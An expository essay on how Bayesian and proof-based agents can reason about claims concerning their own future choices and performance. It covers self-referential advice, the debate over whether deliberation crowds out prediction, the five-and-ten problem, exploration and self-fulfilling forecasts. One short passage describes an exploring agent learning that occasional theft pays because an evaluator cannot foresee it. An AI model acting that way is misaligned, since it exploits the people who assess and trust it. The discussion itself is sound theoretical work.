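# Telling a Bayesian agent about its own future behaviour and performance

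## What does it mean to tell a Bayesian agent something about itself?

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision maker that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use as a model of rational choice. It represents its uncertainty as probabilities, revises them when it learns something, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Most of what it learns is about the outside world, such as the state of a road, the contents of a box or the rules of a game. But a well-informed friend might also tell the agent something about itself, for example that it will take the left-hand road or do well in a town it has never visited. Whether such a remark is true depends partly on what the agent does after hearing it, and the usual rule for learning from evidence does not account for this.

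### The standard model

The agent acts, the environment responds, and the cycle repeats. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation e, which may include a payoff. The history h is the record of all actions and observations so far. The environment, μ, is everything outside the agent that determines what it observes and receives, given what it does. Formally it is a function that turns a history and a new action into a probability for each possible observation:

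μ(e | h, a)

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history of observations ("strategy" is another word for the same thing):

π(h) = a

A policy specifies what the agent would do in histories that never occur as well as in the one that does. If the agent chooses only once, a policy is just an action.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its prior consists of its probabilities before it hears the claim in question, one for each environment that it considers possible:

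P(μ) ≥ 0, with all the P(μ) adding up to 1

When the agent learns that E is true, it conditions on E, which means that it replaces each probability P(X) by the probability of X given E:

P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

An agent that thinks all six faces of a die are equally likely, and then hears that the roll was even, raises its probability for a six from 1/6 to 1/3. Conditioning gives no answer when the evidence had a prior probability of zero. Epistemologists distinguish two kinds of norm, which *Distorted Reflection*, a paper on the norms of Bayesian belief, calls synchronic and diachronic. Synchronic norms govern beliefs at a single time (no negative probabilities, for instance), while diachronic norms link earlier beliefs, new information and later beliefs. Conditioning is a diachronic norm, and claims about the agent itself cause difficulty for norms of this kind.

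Now for choice. Write V(π, μ) for the total payoff that policy π collects on average in environment μ. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those payoffs over all environments, with the prior as weights:

EU(π) = Σ P(μ) × V(π, μ)

The agent follows the policy for which this number is highest. Regret measures how far that policy falls short of the best one for the environment the agent is really in:

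R(π, μ) = (highest V(π′, μ) for any policy π′) − V(π, μ)

Regret measures how much worse an agent does because it doesn't know which environment it is in. It doesn't refer to the emotion. An agent can make the best choices according to its own probabilities and still have high regret.

### An agent outside its world

All of these definitions separate the agent from the environment. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this the dualistic model, in which the agent affects the environment only through its actions and the environment contains no other information about the agent. They think this assumption is accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of the environment they act on.

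*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the dualistic case with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, so he has to consider many possible games, but he never has to think about himself.

The idealised version of Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) describes it as the universal Bayes-optimal agent, which finds its policy by exhaustive search. AIXI considers as a possible environment every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its past actions. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then looks ahead through every sequence of actions and observations up to some horizon, assuming it will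 take the best action at each future turn, and picks the present action with the highest weighted sum of rewards.

The formula maximizes over AIXI's own future actions and never assigns them probabilities. AIXI is also uncomputable, while every environment it considers is computable, so none of those environments could contain an exact copy of it. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an agent who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so her actions are themselves facts about that environment.

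### Nothing to condition on

Suppose someone tells a standard Bayesian agent, "you will press the button". To condition on this, the agent needs the claim's prior probability, P(E). But its prior ranges over environments, and no set of environments corresponds to "the agent presses the button". Pressing is a property of the policy. The agent computes its policy from the prior, so there is no fact about what it will do until the prior has been used.

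Once a Bayesian agent has settled on a policy, it can calculate what it will do and how well it can expect to perform. *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (Dennis, 2023), a doctoral thesis in computer science, notes that a traditional Bayesian agent has such beliefs but can only derive them from its model of the world and its planned strategy, so nobody can supply them directly. A designer can tell the agent that gravity accelerates falling objects by 9 to 10 metres per second per second, and the agent will update, but the designer cannot in the same way tell it that it will lose money on the stock market.

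The designer's only option is to describe the market in enough detail for the agent to work out that it will fail. This is hard because the agent can think of another scheme for every one the designer discredits. The designer can't truthfully say that the market is perfectly efficient and leaves no predictable profit to anyone, since some traders with better knowledge do make money consistently. Traders with this agent's knowledge and abilities cannot, but that is again a claim about the agent. In the standard model, an agent whose model implies that it will get rich concludes that it will, and it has no way to start from "I will not get rich" and conclude that its model is wrong.

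### Acts and performance

A claim is self-referential here if it is addressed to an agent and its truth depends on what the agent does after hearing it. This excludes "You would have failed if I had said nothing", which may be true and useful but concerns an agent that never heard the remark. Dennis represents a self-referential claim as a set of pairs, each made up of a strategy and a world. The claim is true if the set contains the pair made up of the agent's actual strategy and the actual world.

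An act claim is a self-referential claim about which action the agent will take. For example, a friend might tell a diner who is still reading the menu, "You will order the fish." The diner's choice alone determines whether the claim is true, so a contrary diner can make it false by ordering soup.

A performance claim is about how well the agent will do, such as "You won't be able to fix that engine", "you will succeed" or "your regret will be small". Its truth depends on both the agent's policy and the environment. A driver who hears the remark about the engine can change the repair plan, but no plan guarantees that the remark will be false, because the outcome also depends on the engine. Dennis builds the formal theory around claims that, for every strategy, hold in at least one world. Plain act claims don't meet this condition, since the agent could make them false through its own actions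 alone. Dennis leaves them out of the theory, while allowing that there may be a good way to reason about them.

### Three ways to make room

One way to represent these claims is to extend the prior to cover the agent's own actions as well as environments. "You will press the button" then becomes an event with a probability like any other. Everitt and colleagues build such a model, in which a hidden state of the environment may influence both what the agent observes and what it does. The agent's beliefs include probabilities for its own future actions, which serve as its self-model. They have to require every action to have a positive probability. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that knows it will not take an action divides zero by zero when it tries to work out what would follow if it did. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent may have probabilities for its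 own choice at all.

When the prior includes the agent's actions, the agent must also decide whether to treat its own action as evidence about the world, a question that does not arise in the standard model. Evidential decision theory does treat the action as evidence, and weights each possible state s by P(s | a). Causal decision theory rates an action by what it brings about, and uses plain P(s) for states that the action cannot affect. The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that it is full. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are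 already fixed and the second box adds a thousand dollars either way. The evidential answer is not always the intuitive one. Everitt and colleagues also describe a parasite that makes people fond of cats. In that case, evidential decision theory advises against stroking a kitten because stroking it is a sign of infection, even though it does not cause infection.

Another approach leaves the prior unchanged and treats the claim as a restriction on policies. The agent discards every policy that would make the claim false and chooses the best of the rest. This is easy to do with an act claim. If the agent is told "you will press the button", it considers only policies that press the button. But the claim then works as an order, so anyone the agent trusts could make it do something disastrous by predicting that it will. Performance claims raise a further difficulty because the same policy may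 satisfy the claim in one environment and violate it in another. The restriction must therefore specify whether a policy has to satisfy the claim in every environment, on average, or in at least one.

The remaining approach is to translate the claim into one about the environment. For a fixed policy, "you will fail" is true in some environments and false in others. The environments where it is true form an event, and the prior already gives that event a probability. The difficulty is choosing which policy to fix, and Dennis works through an example of this.

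A driver has broken down on the way to an important event and has time for only one repair. A running engine is worth 25, and a mechanic, who always succeeds, costs 5. Hiring the mechanic is therefore worth 20, so it is worth the driver attempting the repair only if the chance of success is at least 0.8. The driver gives probability 0.9 to water in the fuel, 0.09 to a blocked air intake, and much smaller probabilities to four other faults. The timing is actually off, which the driver has hardly considered. A friend says, "You have at most an even chance of fixing this yourself."

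Suppose the driver translates the friend's remark using the plan already in mind, which is to deal with the water. The remark then means that there is no water in the fuel. Conditioning on that raises the probability of a blocked intake from 0.09 to 0.9, so the driver sets to work on the intake, exactly as confident as before. The remark was true of the old plan, but the driver hasn't applied it to the new one.

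Dennis gets a better result by translating the claim separately for each policy that the driver considers. The claim then caps the chance of success at one half for any repair the driver has in mind, so no repair is worth more than 12.5 and the driver calls the mechanic. Dennis calls this translation the agent-referential reading. It requires a more complicated kind of belief, with a different distribution over worlds for each strategy. On the rival, strategy-referential reading, the claim concerns only the policy that the agent ends up with. That reading is circular because the beliefs determine the policy, the policy determines what the claim rules out, and that in turn determines the beliefs.

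On the agent-referential reading, the driver treats the choice of repair as evidence about the engine, even though the two were independent before the friend's advice. This happens because success depends on both the repair and the fault, and learning about a joint effect (a "collider" in causal inference) makes its independent causes correlated. Examples that raise the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory usually involve a predictor or a perfect copy of the agent, but Dennis's example needs only advice from a friend.

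### A button that may be a trap

In a smaller example, an agent chooses once whether to press a button. In environment A, pressing gives a reward of 10. In environment B, pressing is a trap, meaning an action whose loss can never be recovered, and gives a reward of -100. Not pressing gives 0 in both. The prior assigns probability 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B.

| | Environment A (0.8) | Environment B (0.2) |
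|---|---|---|
| Press | payoff 10, regret 0 | payoff −100, regret 100 |
| Leave alone | payoff 0, regret 10 | payoff 0, regret 0 |

Pressing the button has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent doesn't press it. The agent knows that this policy probably forgoes a gain of 10, because it assigns probability 0.8 to a regret of 10 and 0.2 to a regret of 0.

Now suppose a source that the agent trusts completely tells it, "your regret will be at most 1". No policy achieves this in both environments, even if the agent randomizes. Keeping its average regret to 1 would require pressing the button at least nine times in ten in A, but at most once in a hundred in B. Two combinations in the table fit the remark, and the source has not told the agent which one holds. The agent may leave the button alone and be in B, in which case it was right to be cautious and the environment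 is the one it thought unlikely. Or it may press and be in A, the likelier environment, by taking a gamble that it has just valued at −12.

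## Can an agent have probabilities for a choice it is still making?

The simplest way to let an agent learn from "you will press the button" is to extend its prior to cover its own actions. Some philosophers think this cannot work, because an agent has no probabilities for options it is still choosing between. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), Wolfgang Spohn stated the principle that an adequate model of a decision must not contain the decision maker's probabilities for its own acts. Isaac Levi argued for the same view in 1989, and it is now known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

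Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes two theses about an agent that is still choosing. The weak thesis is that the agent never gives an option probability 0 or 1. The strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defend, is that it gives its options no probabilities at all.

A dinner order is a good test of the strong thesis. A diner is reading the menu, and a friend tells her that she will order the fish. The friend has made many such forecasts, always telling her before she ordered, and 19 out of 20 have come true. Anyone else with that evidence would put the probability of fish at about 0.95. If the thesis is true, the diner can't do the same while she is still choosing.

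### Spohn's principle

Spohn first argues that an agent's probabilities for its own options would have no use in its decision. The agent ranks its options by what it expects from each and how much it would like the results, then takes the top one. The probability that it will take a given option plays no part in this ranking, so nobody could work that probability out from the agent's choices or preferences. Spohn thinks a decision model should contain only what shows up in choices and preferences.

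He knows that people talk as if they had such probabilities, as when he says that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this remark as a forecast about the situations he will face. The winter will probably not be warm, and nobody is likely to offer him 1,000 marks to wear shorts. Once he has to decide whether to put the shorts on, the remark is out of place. The diner might likewise say in the afternoon that she will probably have fish, meaning that she will probably find the fish most appealing, but saying so at the table would not answer the waiter. The friend's forecast is harder to set aside than the remark about shorts, because it is made at the table and is backed by a track record.

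The principle affects more than acts. Suppose that some event A is more likely if the agent does H than if it doesn't. Then the agent's other probabilities fix the probability of H:

P(H) = [P(A) − P(A | not H)] / [P(A | H) − P(A | not H)]

Spohn concludes that an agent without probabilities for its acts cannot have unconditional probabilities for anything that depends on them. In the example of the button that may be a trap, the chance that the agent's regret will be at most 1 is 0.8 if it presses the button and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the agent gave "my regret will be at most 1" a probability of 0.5, it would be committed to a probability of 0.5 for pressing. So if Spohn is right, an agent that is still deciding has no prior probability for this performance claim either, and therefore cannot condition on the claim.

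### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn's second argument concerns betting. Decision theorists often measure a person's probabilities by the bets she will accept. If she gives rain a probability of p, a bet that costs C and pays S if it rains is worth pS − C to her, so she buys it whenever C/S is less than p. Because only the ratio matters, if she accepts a bet that costs 4 and pays 6, she should also accept one that costs 10 and pays 15.

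Suppose the diner values the steak at 20 and the fish at 16, and a companion offers her bets on the fish. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument as follows, and the figures for the bets are his.

1. The first bet costs 10 and pays 15, a net gain of 5 if she wins. Fish plus the gain is worth 21, which beats the steak, so she takes the bet and orders the fish.
2. The second bet costs 4 and pays 6, a net gain of 2. Fish plus the gain is worth only 18, so she declines the bet and orders the steak.
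3. The ratio of price to payout is two thirds in both cases, yet she accepts one bet and refuses the other.
4. What decides the matter is the size of the gain, because she controls the act and the gain gives her a reason to perform it. No ratio marks the boundary between the bets she accepts and the bets she refuses.
5. If having a probability means having a betting rate, she has no probability for ordering the fish.

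Rabinowicz objects to the first step. The diner should take the bet only if she is confident that she will then order the fish. If she takes it and orders the steak, she gets 20 − 10 = 10. Let q be the probability that she orders the fish once she has bet on it. Taking the bet is worth 21q + 10(1 − q), which is more than 20 only if q is above 10/11, or about 0.91. So the argument relies on the kind of probability it was meant to eliminate. Spohn could assume that she is certain to do what is best for her, but then she can be certain what she will order, which even the weak thesis rules out.

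The argument does not require certainty. If the offer of a bet merely makes the diner think she is more likely to order the fish, it changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz replies that this argument would also rule out probabilities for future choices, since a bet on next Tuesday's dinner would also give her a reason to order one dish rather than another. Levi and most others accept that people can have such probabilities. One could suppose that she forgets the bet as soon as she has made it, so that it cannot influence her on Tuesday. This doesn't help with tonight's dinner if she bets and orders at the same moment, because she has no time to forget.

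Levi's own argument treats the bet and the order as a single choice. Suppose the diner prefers steak, and her companion offers her a bet that she will order it. She can order steak or fish, with or without betting. Even if the bet pays out only what it costs, betting and ordering steak is worth 20, as much as any alternative. So she is willing to pay the full payout for the bet, which makes her betting rate for the steak 1 and her probability for the fish 0. Levi adds that an option is not open to an agent who is certain that she won't take it. So only her best options are open to her, and the advice to choose the best never rules anything out. Levi thinks that principles of rational choice must sometimes rule something out, so he rejects the assumption that she had probabilities for her options.

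Rabinowicz answers that a person can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them considered alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, the diner can be willing to bet that she will order the steak and then order it, without being willing to make that bet whatever she then orders. Her betting rate depends on the second kind of willingness. A defender of Levi might say that simultaneous choices by one agent are really one choice, so the bet cannot be considered alone. Levi still upheld the thesis in a later reply to Rabinowicz, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

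Even if the defender is right about this, it shows at most that bets are a poor way to measure this particular belief. They are an imperfect way to measure beliefs about rain too. As Rabinowicz points out, someone who offers a bet on rain may know something about the weather, so the offer itself can change the probability. Theorists set this problem aside by imagining a bookmaker with no private information, rather than concluding that nobody has probabilities for rain.

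### What goes missing with the probabilities

Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the strong thesis and thinks deliberation is a reason to have probabilities for one's choice. Someone who is deliberating is uncertain about what she will do, and probability is the best available theory of uncertainty. Suppose that in the afternoon the diner gives probability one half to ordering red wine. According to the thesis, she loses this probability when she starts to deliberate and gains a new one when she has decided, but neither change comes from conditioning on evidence. She can also compare probabilities while she deliberates. She can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.

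The gaps also affect an agent's probabilities about other people. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he can't have a probability that she will worry. If the diner's friend has bet his own money on the fish, she can't have a probability that he will get richer. Spohn would accept both results because they follow from his formula, but they are hard to accept on the strength of an argument about betting.

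Hájek also replies to Levi that an agent can be certain she will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational, and she may deliberate to find out. She also need not be certain of her own rationality. If she likes two wines equally and decides to toss a fair coin, she should surely give each a probability of one half. Being certain that she will order the red wine does not make her unable to order the white, just as the diner can still order the steak after her friend speaks.

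The decision theorist James Joyce (2002) accepts probabilities for one's own acts but gives them a limited role. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes his account as one in which deliberation proceeds in steps and a partly formed intention is a kind of belief about what one will do. The belief is self-justifying because having the intention helps to make it true. Joyce still agrees with Levi that "I am likely to A, so I should A" is always bad reasoning. Hájek also takes from Joyce the point that an agent's own will gives her evidence that outweighs any evidence observers have.

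On this account the diner can start with a probability of about 0.95 for the fish and revise it as she makes up her mind. An early leaning towards the steak should change it only a little, since she presumably had such leanings on earlier evenings when the friend turned out to be right. A firm decision should change it much more. The 0.95 never makes the fish a better dinner. This seems the most plausible treatment of the case so far, because it keeps what is right in Spohn's first argument, that these probabilities are not reasons to choose an act, without denying that she has them.

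### A forecast that has lost its authority

Liu and Price defend a version of the thesis that does not rest on betting. They compare deliberation to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still spinning. The old arrival time may be on record, but nobody should rely on it until the board has settled. Similarly, if Miss Marple was 75% confident at breakfast that the butler did it, but found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over, reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and there is no new figure to report. Real agents take time to update, so such gaps are common, and Hájek's worry about vanishing probabilities applies to ordinary learning as much as to choice.

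Liu and Price think there is a deeper reason in the case of choice, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. When a person asks herself whether she believes something, she normally answers by considering whether it is true, rather than by examining her own psychology. Philosophers call this transparency. Similarly, when she asks what she is going to do, she considers what there is reason to do. Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast and also whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is deciding, he can only treat the second question as a repetition of the first. A phone in his pocket might predict his answer without being responsible for the order.

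This explains well why the diner can't answer the waiter by citing her friend's record, but the forecast may still have some authority. Suppose the waiter wants the wine order first, and she asks for a white because she will probably have the fish. She is using the forecast while still undecided about the main course. Liu and Price could reply that she has briefly stopped deliberating about the food and is looking at herself as an observer would. They could also allow her a probability in some looser sense, since they think much of the dispute is about what to call a credence (a subjective probability). Someone building a formal agent can let it use this probability to choose the wine, but must not let it treat the probability as a reason to choose the fish.

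Spohn later came to a more permissive view. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) still leaves probabilities for acts out of the basic model of a decision, but it adds a "reflexive" model in which the agent represents its own beliefs and desires as causes of what it does. An agent with such a model can predict its own later acts as it predicts other people's, and the model assigns probabilities to all of them. Spohn uses it to argue that even a causal decision theorist should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, provided that the agent's decision was in place early enough to influence the predictor.

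### Whether one will and whether to

In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes two questions rather than two standpoints. One is whether I will do something, which I settle with evidence, as I would for anyone else. The other is whether to do it, which I settle with reasons for or against doing it. A player who predicts that she will lose a match and one who decides to lose it both expect to lose, but they have answered different questions.

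An agent can be certain that it will do something without having decided to do it. In one of Hieronymi's cases, neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. Even if you believe them completely, you still have to decide to walk in order to walk intentionally, and you will decide for reasons such as the fresh air.

She holds that a person can be certain she will do something and still have to decide whether to do it. The belief that the outcome does not depend on the decision is what makes deciding pointless. A person with a 30% chance of developing an untreatable genetic illness is uncertain about the outcome but has nothing to decide. A person whose best friend assures her that she will adopt a child may be certain that she will and still have a hard decision to work through. Her confidence in the forecast only grows as she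 comes to see the reasons her friend expected her to see.

If Hieronymi is right, the diner can be sure of the fish and still read the menu, which makes her a counterexample to the weak thesis as well as the strong one. The difficult cases are those in which the forecast and the diner's own judgement disagree, for instance if her doctor has forbidden fish. Hieronymi thinks the trouble then lies in the disagreement, a familiar kind of weakness of will, and not in the fact that she has made a prediction about herself. (Some agents would respond to such a forecast by making it false, which raises a separate problem about what one can truthfully tell them.)

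Her argument is persuasive when applied to people. It assumes that someone who is certain of ordering the fish can still judge what the steak would be like. People do this easily, but it is surprisingly hard to define a formal agent that can.

### Sure of taking the $5

Suppose an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. For some reason it is certain that it will take the $5. If it compares its options by conditioning, it has to divide zero by zero to rate the larger bill:

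P(get $10 | take $10) = P(get $10 and take $10) / P(take $10) = 0/0

The agent has no expected value for taking the $10, so it cannot find out that the $10 is better. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this problem is hard to avoid in the usual Bayesian setting. A Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own source code, it should already know what it will do.

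One response is to stop defining conditional probabilities as ratios. Hájek has long argued for this on other grounds, and Rabinowicz suggests that an agent might have a probability for B given A even if it gives A a probability of zero. The agent could then believe that it would get $10 if it took the $10, but believing that it would get nothing would be just as consistent with its other probabilities. Causal decision theory also avoids the division, but it needs a separate account of what each act would bring about, and an agent whose model of the world includes itself needs some way to get that account.

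An agent that is slightly uncertain about its choice can still misjudge the option it expects to reject. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would be going wrong too. The expected value of going right is therefore well defined but very low. If the agent goes left only for this reason, it is making a mistake, because an undamaged agent might do perfectly well on the right-hand path.

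### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof, when choosing between $5 and $10, can prove that taking the $10 pays nothing and therefore take the $5. The argument depends on Löb's theorem (1955), which applies to formal systems that can express claims about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

This is stranger than it looks. One might expect a sensible system to prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" for every P, since that only amounts to trusting its own proofs. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can do so only for the statements that it can prove anyway. (The same fact limits an agent's ability to prove that its own reasoning will serve it well.)

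Demski and Garrabrant's agent knows its own program and the program of its environment, which pays the amount on whichever bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail and the agent to get $10.

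Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of S.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The environment pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement whose first part is false counts as true, whatever comes after the "then". So the second half of S is true as well.
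5. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, then S is true.
6. The agent knows both programs, so it can go through steps 1 to 5 and prove the statement in step 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S.
8. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

The argument is valid, and S is true. The agent gets $5 if it takes the $5, and "if it takes the $10 it gets $0" is true because it never takes the $10. The mistake is in the agent's design, which treats this kind of "if" as a guide to what would happen if it acted differently. More thinking will not help, because the agent's reasoning contains no error for it to find.

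A spurious proof can also mislead an agent whose rule seems less contrived than taking the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs of both acts, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever act comes out better. In the simple version of the problem, this agent takes the $10 because the true payoffs have very short proofs. But if the environment is a more complicated program that always pays the same amounts, the proof of the true payoffs is longer while the spurious proof is about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first. Being only 95% sure that it faces this problem doesn't help the agent, because the same reasoning can still work within that 95%.

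### Random exploration and the contrary rule

One proposed fix, which computer scientists call epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent pick an action at random a small fraction of the time, so that no action has probability zero. If the agent faces similar choices often enough, it also sees what happens when it takes the $10. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

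The obvious drawback of exploration is that the agent must actually do things it thinks are bad. Suppose an agent meets the button every day and presses it at random one day in a hundred. The chance that it presses the button at least once in 100 days is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and if the button is a trap, one press is enough to trigger it. Exploration is also of little use to an agent that will face a choice only once.

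Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a subtler problem with exploration using the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who would not steal. An applicant who steals only rarely, as a random experiment, may still get the job and profit from the theft, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly deserves punishment. Someone who steals as a matter of policy won't be hired, so an agent that explores can learn that theft is profitable even though a policy of theft is not.

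The other repair is a rule that makes the agent do whatever it has proved it will not do. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take the $10, and if it finds one, it takes the $10. This blocks step 2 of the argument above. S implies that the agent gets $0 if it takes the $10, while the environment's program implies that it gets $10. Together they imply that it doesn't take the $10. So a proof of S would quickly yield a proof that the agent won't take the $10, and the rule would make the agent take it. As long as the agent's axioms are true, it never finds such a proof, so the rule is never triggered. The first search must go slightly deeper than the search for payoffs, or the agent might find a proof of S but miss the proof that it won't take the $10.

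Demski and Garrabrant mention a version of the rule for probabilities, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. They recommend it as a way to implement exploration, so it has the same drawbacks as exploration. The version for proofs does less harm because a sound agent never has to act on it, but it removes only one source of bad reasoning about alternatives, and the agent still can't use it to work out what those alternatives would lead to.

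The rule also makes the agent handle claims about itself badly. The agent can't know what it will choose until it has chosen, so it can never be like Hieronymi's diner, who is sure of ordering the fish and orders it for good reasons. The rule is also safe only if everything the agent treats as an axiom is true. For example, if the agent accepts a trusted adviser's statements as axioms, it will press a button when the adviser says "you will not press the button".

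## Which claims about an agent stay true once it has heard them?

If an adviser tells an agent that it will not press a button, and the agent presses it because of this, the adviser's statement is false. The adviser may still have been right about what the agent was going to do before hearing the statement. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay based an account of free choice on this difference in a 1960 article in *Mind*.

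### A correct prediction that she need not accept

MacKay assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is a fully deterministic machine. *A critical analysis of Donald M. MacKay's contribution to theology and science* (Coghill, 2023) describes the thought experiment, in which a scientist reads every detail of a woman's brain without disturbing it and calculates that she will press a button a minute later.

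1. Part of her brain stores what she believes, so it changes whenever her beliefs change.
2. The scientist's calculation starts from the state of that part before she has heard the prediction.
3. If she comes to believe the prediction, that part of her brain is no longer in the state the calculation started from.
4. So the calculation does not show what she will do once she believes it.
5. Onlookers who say nothing to her are correct to expect her to press the button, but she would not be making a mistake if she refused to believe it.

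Once the minute is over, she can accept the prediction like anyone else. Until then, it has no unconditional claim to her assent, as MacKay (1970) puts it in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*. He explains that a person is obliged in this way to accept a claim, whether she likes it or not, if she accepts the theory and data behind it. For example, anyone who accepts celestial mechanics is obliged to accept the predicted date of an eclipse.

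MacKay inferred that the woman's choice stays open until she makes it, even in a deterministic world. This conclusion seems stronger than his argument supports. A programmer could easily make a computer print 1 whenever someone types 0, and 0 whenever someone types 1. Any prediction of its output that someone typed in would be false, yet nobody would call the computer free. An onlooker who hears the scientist speak may also be able to predict how the woman will react.

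MacKay held that some statements have a different truth value for the agent and for the onlookers, which several critics found hard to accept. Coghill points out that everyone, including the woman, can accept the conditional statement "if her brain is in this state, she will press the button". But she can't learn from it what she will do now, because hearing the prediction has changed the state of her brain.

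The main objection is that the scientist could allow for the effect of telling her the prediction. The philosopher William Hasker proposed a prediction which states, among other things, that she will believe it. MacKay agreed that she would be correct to believe such a prediction, but replied that she would not be incorrect to disbelieve it, since her disbelief would make it false. Hasker answered that by this standard no prediction could have a claim to her assent, which makes the doctrine true but empty. Coghill adds that she may be unable to disbelieve the prediction. For example, he would agree at once if someone told him he was about to order a full English breakfast without beans.

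Hasker's objection seems right. MacKay's reply shows that the woman's disbelief would matter, but not that nobody can truthfully tell her what she will do. MacKay also argued that a predictor who tried to adjust for his own influence would have to adjust for the effects of that adjustment, and so on without end. But six years before the article in *Mind*, economists had shown how this regress can stop.

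### Three reactions to a forecast

Suppose an adviser announces that the agent will press the button with probability q, and the agent hears this and reacts. Let r(q) be the probability that it then presses. The function r is the agent's reaction function, and the announcement is true if

r(q) = q

A number that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of r. The equation makes sense whether or not the agent may assign probabilities to its own choice, because q is the adviser's number.

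For an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, the reaction function may be constant. The agent in the button example values pressing at −12, so if the announcement tells it nothing new about the button, it won't press, whatever the adviser says. Then r(q) = 0 for every q, and the only true announcement is that it won't press. Three other agents react to the announced number itself.

| | Told 0.2 | Told 0.5 | Told 0.9 | True announcements |
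|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Smoothed contrarian, r(q) = 1 − q | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| Conformist, r(q) = 3q² − 2q³ | 0.104 | 0.5 | 0.972 | 0, 1/2 and 1 |

The contrarian is certain to press if the adviser announces a probability of pressing below 1/2, and certain not to press if he announces any other probability, so no announcement is true. The adviser can know this and write the correct forecast in a sealed envelope, but telling the contrarian that forecast would make it false.

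When the smoothed contrarian is told that it will act with probability p, it acts with probability 1 − p, perhaps by spinning a wheel with those odds. If the adviser announces 0.9, the true probability becomes 0.1. If he corrects his forecast to 0.1, the true probability becomes 0.9, and he can keep correcting it this way forever, which is MacKay's regress. He could have avoided this by announcing 1/2 at the start, because the true probability would then also have been 1/2.

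The conformist tends to do what people expect of it. Its fixed points come from a little algebra:

3q² − 2q³ = q, so q(2q − 1)(q − 1) = 0

The solutions 0 and 1 are stable, and 1/2 is unstable. If the adviser announces 0.6, the probability becomes 0.648. If he then announces 0.648, it becomes about 0.716, and repeating this gives 0.803, then 0.899, and so on towards 1. Starting from 0.4, the same process leads towards 0. This happens because the slope of r is 0 at 0 and 1, where small errors shrink, and 1.5 at 1/2, where they grow by about half at each step.

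In an example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2013), Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so r(q) = q. If a friend he trusts tells him his chance, the announcement is true whatever the number, whether 90% or 10%.

### When a true announcement must exist

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954 whether a public forecast can be correct when people react to it. For example, farmers who believe a forecast of a wheat glut and a low price might plant less, which would raise the price. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) reconstructs their theorem. They assumed that the predicted quantity has a lower and an upper limit, and that the reaction function, which gives the outcome that follows each forecast, is continuous between them. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees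 at least one fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon applied the result to election forecasts, also in 1954, because voters may react to a forecast by supporting the likely winner or the other side.

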